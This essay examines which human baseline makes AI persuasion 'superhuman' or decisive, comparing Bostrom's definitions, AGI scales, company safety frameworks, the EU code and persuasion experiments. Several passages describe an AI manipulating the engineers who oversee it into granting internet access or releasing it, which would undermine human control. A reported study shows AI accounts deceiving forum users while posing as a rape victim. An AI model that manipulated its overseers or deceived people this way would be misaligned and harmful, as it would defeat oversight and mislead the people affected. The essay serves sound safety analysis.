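# What baseline makes an AI's social manipulation superhuman or strategically decisive

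## What a claim of superhuman manipulation compares

Superhuman persuasion is an AI system's ability to change what people believe or do better than humans can. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Three years later, Elon Musk predicted in a post that a great many people, perhaps including himself, would be swayed by super-persuasive superintelligences. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes both posts. Neither man said which humans the AI would have to outperform. "Better than humans" could mean better than an average person, the best salesperson, a political party with a thousand staff, or everyone who might try to stop it.

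People who read the same evidence already reach different verdicts on whether AI persuasion is superhuman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in which AI systems shifted opinions further than champion debaters did. Clark (2026) headed his item on the paper "AI can decisively out-persuade humans" in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research. Tadepalli called the leading systems superhuman "on paper" but found no sign of the effect in elections or on social media. Linch (2026) put them somewhere between the median person and the median professional in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. None of the three disputes that the AI won the contests, but they disagree about what ability those wins demonstrate.

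### Persuasion, manipulation and social manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether fair or unfair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion, which uses threats or other incentives that nobody could refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. A persuaded person could, at least in theory, have said no. Within persuasion, the paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which deceives people or bypasses their judgement, for instance by playing on a known bias. Manipulation doesn't always involve deception, since a fundraiser can make someone feel guilty enough to give without lying.

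Sources differ on how persuasion relates to manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping, with manipulation often covert. A common test for manipulation is whether the influence bypassed the person's rationality, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test wrongly includes some influence and misses some manipulation. Real conversations can also mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

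Social manipulation is an even broader term, and a slightly misleading one because it includes fair means of influence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for the whole skill of modelling, persuading and manipulating people and organisations. It is one of six abilities that he thinks could matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. He says an AI has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of these abilities relative to other agents. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging others to take a desired course of action.

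Most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense. They record how far people changed their minds, without separating the effect of good arguments from the effect of tricks. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of harmful manipulation with 10,101 participants. In one condition they told the AI to use manipulative techniques, but they still called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because a change of mind could come from fair or unfair cues. They counted the manipulative cues separately, and the count did not reliably predict success.

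Arguments about an AI takeover depend on the AI persuading particular people, such as the engineers who control its access to the internet or the officers with authority over weapons. The AI has to get those people to act, probably against their training, while others are trying to prevent it, and it may need them to keep quiet for months. Tadepalli describes the worry as one about timing, since an AI might talk people into doing things in the world before it can do them itself. A finding that strangers' views moved a few points on a policy question is some evidence about that danger, but not enough, because moving those views is a much easier task.

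### The five parts of a comparison

Any claim that an AI out-persuades humans has five parts, even if the speaker doesn't state them all. The comparator, or baseline, is the person, group or institution the AI has to beat. The other parts are the task, the resources each side may use (such as time, money and access to people), the influence targets (the people or organisations to be persuaded), and the outcome that counts as success.

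Hackenburg and colleagues specified all five. Their comparators ranged from randomly selected online workers to professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. The task was a text conversation of two to ten exchanges about either a British policy question or a donation to the charity Save the Children. The debaters' resources were three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and the prospect of a £1,000 prize, though nobody could paste in prepared text. The AI's resource was throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The targets were adults from an online survey panel who chose to take part for roughly £12 an hour. The outcome was agreement with the policy on a scale, or money given. When the researchers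 held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared.

For example, suppose a chatbot argues for a new bus lane in a town and beats the humans when the five parts are as in the middle column below. Each row changes one part and keeps the other four the same.

| Part | The chatbot wins | The chatbot does not win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | Volunteers with no training | A local campaigner whom the whole town knows and trusts |
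| Task | A typed chat with one person | Calming an angry public meeting |
| Resources | Fifteen minutes, any typing speed | Fifteen minutes, at human typing speed and message length |
| Targets | Paid participants with no strong view | Shopkeepers who expect to lose their parking |
| Outcome | Agreement on a questionnaire straight afterwards | Turning up to vote for the lane six months later |

Every row describes the same software. Calling it superhuman is incomplete without the parts of the comparison, including whom it is being compared with.

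The parts of the comparison can also bias a test against the AI. Linch notes that practical and ethical constraints make it hard for laboratory researchers to draw out everything a model can do, and expects illegitimate AI persuasion in the real world to be "unethical and unfair". A test that forbids lying may therefore understate what someone could do by using the same system to lie.

### Reading a persuasive effect

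Researchers usually report the outcome as a persuasive effect, which is the average shift in attitude or behaviour relative to a control group, in percentage points. Suppose 1,000 residents rate their support for the bus lane from 0 to 100. Half then talk with the chatbot about the lane, and half talk with it about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 45. Afterwards, the bus-lane group averages 53 and the cooking group 46. Support rose by 8 points in the bus-lane group, but the effect is 53 − 46 = 7 points because support also rose by a point in the cooking group.

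An average shift of seven points can occur without seven people in a hundred changing sides. Everyone might have moved by seven points, in which case a resident who began at 30 ends at 37 and still opposes the lane. Or one resident in ten might have moved by seventy while the rest stayed put. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Seven points mean seven extra people in every hundred only when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as signing a petition. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant had a £1 bonus to keep or give away, so one point meant one extra penny donated per person on average.

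The measured effect also depends on the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their control group a chat on a neutral topic, much like the cooking conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a set of information cards that already leaned to one side, so their figure measures how much talking to the AI adds to the effect of one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably score lower in the second design, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Comparisons between persuaders can also mislead, because headline writers will tend to report the relative difference instead of the absolute one. If a human campaigner manages 5 points and the chatbot manages 7, the chatbot is 2 points better in absolute terms and 40 percent better in relative terms.

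The effect outside the study also depends on how long it lasts and how many people it reaches. If the researchers ask the residents again six months later and find the groups at 47 and 46, the retained effect, meaning the part still measurable, is one of the original seven points. Take-up is the share of intended targets who receive and attend to the message or conversation. It was complete in the study because the researchers paid people to talk. If the council offers the same chat to the whole town and 2 residents in 100 accept, the average shift across the town is 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 points, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive as before. Simon considers it harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them.

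### Four baselines, and the step to decisive power

Of the five parts of the claim, the comparator most determines what would follow if the AI outperformed it. The least demanding of the four relevant baselines is the best individual persuaders, such as champion debaters, star salespeople and gifted politicians. Linch's scale of persuasive ability compares an AI with individuals, from the median human to peak performers such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy, and its top tier requires the AI to be meaningfully better than all of them.

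The advertising and campaign industries rely more on budgets, data and repetition than on skill in any one conversation. A state's propaganda apparatus can also control what people hear from others. The last baseline is the combined resistance of humanity rather than a persuader. It consists of everything that keeps anyone from steering a society: individual doubt, warnings, institutions, rival persuaders and rival AIs.

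Researchers can test an AI against a champion debater in an afternoon, but the result would say little about how much power the AI could gain, because champion debaters are not especially powerful. An ability to overcome the combined resistance of humanity would imply a great deal of power, but nobody has a way to test for it. A more demanding baseline therefore seems to make it safer to infer power from superiority, but harder to establish that the AI is superior.

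A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have sufficed for world domination in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The power of persuasive skill also depends on the situation. A system that nobody could have resisted in 2020 might achieve little among many equally persuasive rivals.

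An AI can be superhuman at persuasion without having a decisive advantage. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades without gaining control of anything. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results favour the AI, point out that a persuasive system still has to reach its targets through platforms that check who is logging in. They also suggest that if both sides of a contest have the best systems, leverage could pass to the companies that build and control those systems.

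*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more general doubt, denying that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. As Davis reads him, Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to humans as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. Similarly, a large gain in persuasiveness may not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

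In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), Altman was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover. Accidental influence could exceed any human's without giving anyone control, because nobody would be directing it.

An AI could also have a decisive advantage without superhuman persuasion. For example, an AI that can design a weapon no one else could build might need only one person to accept a parcel and follow some instructions, and ordinary swindlers find such people every day. The plan would fail without the manipulation, but the manipulation would be no better than a human's, and the advantage would come from the weapon.

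## How published definitions set the bar

Published definitions of superhuman or dangerous persuasion either compare the AI with people, such as the person it is trying to persuade or a large team of experts, or specify an amount of harm it must be able to cause. Bostrom's definition is a comparison with people, and its exact wording bears on whether skill at manipulation would be decisive.

### Bostrom's wording

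In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines superpowers by tasks because he doubts that test scores would be very informative. He argues that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He has the same doubt about Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. His tasks are social manipulation, intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He requires only that a system "sufficiently excels" at one of them (p. 93).

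He doesn't explain there how much is sufficient, but on page 104 he sets two standards. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, excelling means having a skill that is "high in comparison to the skills of other agents", and his examples of such agents are strategic rivals, influence targets and computer security experts. For the other three tasks, the AI has to "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization".

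The three examples appear to match the three tasks in order. If so, the comparator for social manipulation is the influence target, not a rival persuader. Hacking works the same way, since the security expert is the hacker's opponent and the hacker excels by getting past the expert's defences. An influence target isn't trying to persuade anybody, but can resist persuasion, for example by checking a story, noticing flattery, or asking a colleague before agreeing.

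On this reading, a contest between an AI and human persuaders doesn't measure what Bostrom defined. The debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues competed with the AI for the same audience. Beating them shows that the AI is better at persuading that audience, but both could be weak against an engineer who has been trained to refuse. Conversely, a machine that argues worse than a champion debater could still far outclass targets who don't suspect that anyone is trying to manipulate them. Bostrom writes "such as" before his examples, though, so he may not have meant to exclude other persuaders.

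An AI that falls short of the standard today might meet it later. Bostrom points out that a system good at improving intelligence could use that ability to build the social skills it lacks. A test of current persuasive skill is therefore a less reliable guide to the future abilities of a system that can improve itself.

### Whether two agents can hold the same superpower

Bostrom concludes from his definition that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. This does follow for the three tasks that use the combined-capabilities standard.

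An agent has the superpower only if it is more capable than everyone else as a group. A group can do at least as much as any one of its members, so the agent must also be more capable than every other individual agent. Two agents therefore can't have the same superpower at once, because each would have to be more capable than the other. Where capabilities simply add up, as economic output roughly does, the standard amounts to holding more than half of the world's total, which only one agent can do at a time.

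The proof fails if the AI is compared with the people it is trying to influence. Suppose the task is to talk a bank manager into approving an improper transfer. One AI succeeds with 60 managers in 100 and a second AI with 55, while the best team of human swindlers succeeds with 5. Both AIs far outclass the managers, so both have the superpower, and the definition allows any number of other AIs to have it too.

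The combined standard gives a different result in the same example. The second AI fails because the rest of the world includes the first. The first AI may be ahead of everyone else, but by at most five managers in a hundred, which hardly counts as "substantially". So neither AI has the superpower, but the managers are no safer, since more than half of them still approve the transfer.

Bostrom's conclusion holds if "other agents" means every other agent, taken one at a time. Two AIs can't each be far better than the other, so at most one could qualify. But this reading doesn't fit the mention of influence targets very well. It also sets a much lower bar than the combined standard, since the AI would only have to beat the best single opponent. Bostrom's conclusion is easiest to defend for strategizing, because two strategic rivals are each other's comparators. It is harder to defend for social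 manipulation and hacking, since two AIs can manipulate the same people without ever interacting with each other.

He seems to have noticed the difficulty. In note 29 to the chapter, he allows that it may be useful to say that two AIs each have a given superpower. In this "extended sense", an agent has a superpower relative to a "field of action", which could include all of human civilisation but exclude the other AI. Both AIs in the bank example would then qualify, since each is far better than any human team.

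A drawback is that the excluded AI might be the main obstacle. If the second AI worked for the bank and screened the managers' calls, the first AI's record against unaided humans would be a poor guide to its chances. A field of action can also be very small, so a card sharp might have a superpower relative to one pub. Anyone who claims a superpower in the extended sense needs to say what the field is and, before inferring decisive power from it, show that nobody outside the field can interfere.

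The limit of one agent matters to Bostrom's larger argument. He thinks an agent with no competitors needs only a minimum level of ability, because it can develop the rest in its own time, while an agent with competitors also needs to be ahead of them. He calls this the main reason the speed of AI progress matters, since a project that pulls ahead quickly is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If several AIs become equally good manipulators at about the same time, they could all have the superpower under the influence-target standard, but none would have a decisive advantage from that alone.

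### Applying the civilisation standard to persuasion

In *Superintelligence 8*, her 2014 summary, AI researcher Katja Grace applied one standard to all six superpowers. In her version, Bostrom counts these abilities as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That makes his conclusion about a single holder valid for social manipulation too. It also means the AI must outdo nearly the whole world rather than the target it is trying to influence, which Bostrom's text doesn't require for this task.

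It is hard to say what the combined persuasive capability of civilisation would be, because persuasion, unlike economic output, has no natural total. Bostrom notes that a narrow AI that made its owners several billion dollars a year would still earn only about a ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world economy. By contrast, a thousand average salespeople can sell to more customers than one brilliant salesperson, but they can't all talk to the same customer at once.

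One possible baseline is every change of mind that human persuaders bring about in a year, which would require an AI to outdo all the world's advertisers, preachers, teachers and parents combined. Another is what humanity could achieve with a single target if it coordinated perfectly, using its best interviewers, the target's friends, and investigators who find out what the target wants. An AI could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a system that sends slightly effective messages to billions of people might pass the first test but fail the second.

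Grace's version makes it safer to infer that an AI with the superpower would gain power, because an agent that could out-persuade everyone else combined would have few rivals left. But a company that adopted this definition could truthfully report that its AI lacked the superpower even while the AI was persuading a gatekeeper to give it internet access. One takeover scenario in Bostrom's book, which he credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, requires only one human accomplice, and Bostrom describes the skill of finding and persuading one as merely human.

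### Scales for general intelligence

Researchers have also proposed scales for AI as a whole, which define the human comparison more precisely but don't mention control of the world. *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes one such scale. Its lowest level above "No AI" is Emerging, for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th and Virtuoso the 99th. Superhuman means outperforming every human. The scale covers both general systems and those with one narrow skill, so an AI could be Superhuman at persuasion alone.

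A percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. OpenAI, for example, ranked its models' arguments against Reddit users' replies. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who can't write English. For persuasion, it isn't obvious whom to leave out, because almost everyone does it. In a country of 50 million adults, half a million people are at least as persuasive as a system at the 99th percentile of all adults. If the group is 10,000 professional fundraisers, only 100 of them match or beat a system at that percentile, which makes the system much more impressive.

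A percentile also ranks people without measuring how far apart they are. An AI that slightly outperforms every human persuader and one that outperforms them tenfold both count as Superhuman. Bostrom's complaint about IQ applies here, since we can't infer from either result what the system could get people to do.

The top level of the scale compares the AI with individuals, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare it with groups. They use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They measure a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size, so adding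 members can't lower the standard.

The same paper sets the group at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the AI would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the human baseline because people perform better as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by first building one. They also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance would be virtually unchanged by adding a large group of humans to it. They did not adopt this definition, partly because it could set a much higher bar if humans can use AI to amplify their own abilities.

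For persuasion, the size of the team is easier to apply than the deadline. Tens of thousands of expert persuaders would make a very large public relations company, and one can at least imagine giving such a company and an AI the same task. But some persuasion can't be rushed. An AI can write ten years' worth of leaflets in an afternoon, but a relationship that takes a human agent ten years to build may not form much faster with an AI, because the other person still lives at normal speed. An AI might therefore miss the deadline even if it were the better persuader.

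Fixing the date at 2010 also separates this standard from Bostrom's. An AI that surpasses experts equipped with 2010 technology meets the standard permanently. Whether it has an advantage over the people it actually meets depends on the tools they have at the time, which might include another AI. The standard is therefore a consistent measure of progress, but it doesn't reliably predict who would win a struggle for power.

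Genewein and colleagues also require breadth, so they exclude AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which is superhuman in only one domain. A system that could persuade anyone of anything but was ordinary at everything else wouldn't be an ASI either. A system could also qualify as an ASI without being superhuman at persuasion, because the definition requires superhuman ability at "virtually all" tasks, not every task.

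### OpenAI's four persuasion levels and their removal

AI companies set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) described how OpenAI would track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Models were rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and to stopping further development of any that still scored Critical.

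A model reached Medium on persuasion if it could create content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article. Anything weaker was Low. For High, the content had to be as effective as a "country-wide change agent", enough to significantly affect elections or democratic outcomes. For Critical, it had to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

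The basis of comparison changes with each level. Medium compares the AI with ordinary human writing. High still refers to a human agent of some kind, but defines that agent by an effect on a country. Critical describes what happens to the targets, with no human comparator, which brings it close to Bostrom's influence-target standard. No known human persuader can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, so a Critical model would be superhuman, and evaluators could establish this without testing it against a human.

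The best individual persuaders fall somewhere in the wide gap between an average news article and someone who can swing an election. The AI systems that beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were more persuasive than an average article, but shifting paid volunteers' opinions by a few points doesn't make a system a country-wide change agent. Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, such a system could reasonably have stayed at Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

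Some readers also thought the Critical thresholds, at the top of the scale, were too high. One was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the framework overall but warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that getting these thresholds wrong could mean losing everything. For persuasion, the words "almost anyone" are a particular problem. A model that could convince one person in twenty to act against their interests would fall far short of Critical, but it might still find an accomplice in a laboratory with a hundred employees if it could talk to all of them before anyone raised the alarm.

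In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead handle the risk through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse such as influence operations, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The list of topics for further research includes sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance by a model, but not persuasion.

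The same update redefined the remaining levels by harm. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and whose harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in public opinion doesn't fit the last condition well, though a single conversation in which a model persuades someone to release it might. OpenAI's old persuasion levels weren't designed around that case.

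The replacement measures cover what people may use the models for and how OpenAI responds when it detects misuse, regardless of how persuasive a model is. The framework has no persuasion level that would delay a model's release, even if the model were ten times as persuasive as the last.

### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a Critical Capability Level. The term means a level of capability at which, without protective measures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes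 contexts". A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind was still tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations for it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) keeps this core. A model reaches the level if it can cause such changes over the course of people's interactions with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The company still labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

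The bar here is a level of harm, and the text doesn't require the model to outperform human persuaders. A footnote defines "additional" harm as harm beyond "a baseline without generative AI", so the comparison is between a world with generative AI and one without it.

A model can add a lot of harm without being exceptionally persuasive. Suppose a gang of phone scammers reaches 10,000 people a month and defrauds 1 in 100 of them, or 100 people. Equally convincing software that reaches a million people a month would defraud 10,000. The additional 9,900 victims a month come entirely from volume. Conversely, a model could out-argue any human debater and add little harm if its targets refused to talk to it or their banks blocked the payments.

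Google DeepMind (March 2026) described tests that resemble this baseline on a small scale, because one group of participants had no AI. Such tests can't show whether the AI's effect would reach "severe scale", because that depends on how many people the model reaches and what they do afterwards.

Several words in the threshold are undefined. Google DeepMind doesn't list the "identified" contexts in the framework, or say how large a "substantial" change is or how many victims or dollars count as "severe". Two honest assessors could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

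Google DeepMind's 2026 revision raised the recommended security for models at this level, to protect them better against theft by non-state groups and insiders. It recommends no more than that because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Slow harm fits OpenAI's criteria badly, but Google DeepMind responded to it by keeping the threshold and recommending lighter security. The revision also introduced a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe harm. So far, these levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but not manipulation.

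When a model reaches the manipulation level, Google DeepMind may also consider what other publicly available models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similar models are already on the market with few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, each release can look harmless compared with the others while the total amount of manipulation keeps growing.

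For arguments about takeover, the largest gap is that the manipulation level concerns misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate other people. Google DeepMind requires the risk from misuse to be acceptable before it releases a model outside the company, but not before its own staff use it. If a model manipulated the engineers in charge of it, the framework would treat that as misalignment. A model reaches the relevant misalignment level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Persuading an overseer could be one way to do that, but this level doesn't mention persuasion, so an evaluator could test for hidden actions and never test whether the model can persuade the person watching it.

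### Harmful manipulation in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does mention important individuals. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

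The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Including decision-makers matters because a model that worked only on ministers and generals would barely affect an average over thousands of survey participants. The description emphasises long conversations and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

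The code's definition describes a type of harm but doesn't set a level. It refers to models that significantly enhance the ability to persuade, without saying whose ability or by how much. Instead, each signatory must define measurable risk tiers for its own models, based on their capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. One might compare its model with professional campaigners, while the other might estimate the number of victims.

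OpenAI and Google both signed the code. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared, so by signing, it committed to assessing a closely related risk again, at least for models it offers in Europe.

### One system under each definition

No two of the definitions below use quite the same criteria, and the differences are easier to see when applied to a single imaginary system. Suppose an AI persuades people in private text conversations more often than any individual human can. Two rival companies sell models that persuade just as well. Few people open the messages the AI sends, and it is ordinary at everything except persuasion.

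| Definition | Does the system reach the bar? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, compared with influence targets | Unclear | Beating other persuaders doesn't show how well a wary target can resist |
| Grace's version, compared with the rest of civilisation | No | The rest of civilisation includes two equally good models |
| *Levels of AGI*, Superhuman | Yes, for one narrow skill | It outperforms every individual human |
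| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | No | It is superhuman in only one domain |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework, High | Probably not | It reaches too few people to change an election |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework, Critical | Unclear | The best human persuader is far from able to convince almost anyone |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Depends on who uses it and on whom | A few victims in high-stakes positions could mean severe harm |
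| EU code | Depends on the company | The company defines its own tiers |

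## The best individual persuaders as the baseline

When an AI is compared with individual persuaders, "human level" can mean the level of any of four groups: average people, such as those who sign up for an online survey; selected talent, meaning the top performers in a large untrained group; trained experts, who persuade for a living or compete at it; or the very best persuaders, living or dead. An AI that outperforms one of these groups may still fail to outperform the next.

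Researchers have tested AI against average people, people selected for talent and trained experts. Nobody has tested it against the best persuader alive, and it isn't obvious how to identify that person.

### How the comparison developed

Older tests mostly compared AI with average people. OpenAI built one from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The company collected old posts and persuasive human replies, had its models write replies to the posts, and asked human evaluators to grade both sets of replies from 1 to 5. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, put three of the company's models between the 80th and 90th percentiles of humans.

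The percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, so a model at the 85th percentile fails to beat a random human reply about 15 times in 100. OpenAI reserved the term "clear superhuman performance" for scores far above the 95th percentile. The evaluators graded how persuasive a reply looked to them, not whether it changed the mind of the person who wrote the post.

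Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure that directly by posting AI replies on the live forum without telling anyone. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they replied to 1,061 posts. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17 percent of the replies earned a delta when the AI was given only the post. The rate was 18 percent when the AI was also given another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, based on past comments. It was 9 percent for a model trained to imitate successful comments, and 3 percent for human commenters. The personalised version ranked in the 98th percentile among the forum's experts, whom the researchers defined as regular commenters with at least 30 earlier deltas.

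These figures, the most striking of their time, came from a weak comparison. The researchers randomised which version of the AI replied to a post, but not whether the reply came from a human or an AI. The human figure covers everyone's ordinary comments, including hasty ones, whereas the AI system wrote 16 drafts for each reply and posted the one that another model ranked best. The researchers also had to drop more than half of the posts because users had deleted them, leaving 478.

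The AI accounts also had the advantage of lying. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the moderators' finding that the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The forum bans AI comments, and its members hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

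Another weakness of the early tests was that the human persuaders often had no reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited as Schoenegger et al.) paid the human persuaders for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz-takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. Quiz-takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human.

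Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Misleading arguments from humans cut that to 62 percent, and misleading arguments from Claude cut it to 55. But the lead shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start by about a point with each question, while the humans' success rate stayed flat. Quiz-takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers also followed its later advice much less often, which didn't happen with human partners. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans.

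*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the Claude quiz. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point.

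The result fairly summarizes an earlier period, but it is out of date. The search for studies stopped in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven showed people a single written message instead of a conversation. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of zero includes some real wins and losses for the AI.

### Tournament winners, canvassers and debaters

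Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, released in June 2026 and revised in November. Their four experiments, three on British policy and one on donations, comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

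The policy experiments covered ten policies. The software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat, without revealing whether the partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to focus on facts and evidence.

The researchers chose their human groups to represent different kinds of ability. They selected one group through a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on the policies for every group, picking the ones they expected to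 argue best.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation for results, three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
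| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation for results, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, but about £10 per conversation for results, plus eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI keeps half its lead when the baseline rises from average people to coached experts. Selecting the best untrained people added 2.5 points to the human effect. Replacing them with debaters who averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience added only about one more point. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they are used to speaking to people and had to type in the experiment.

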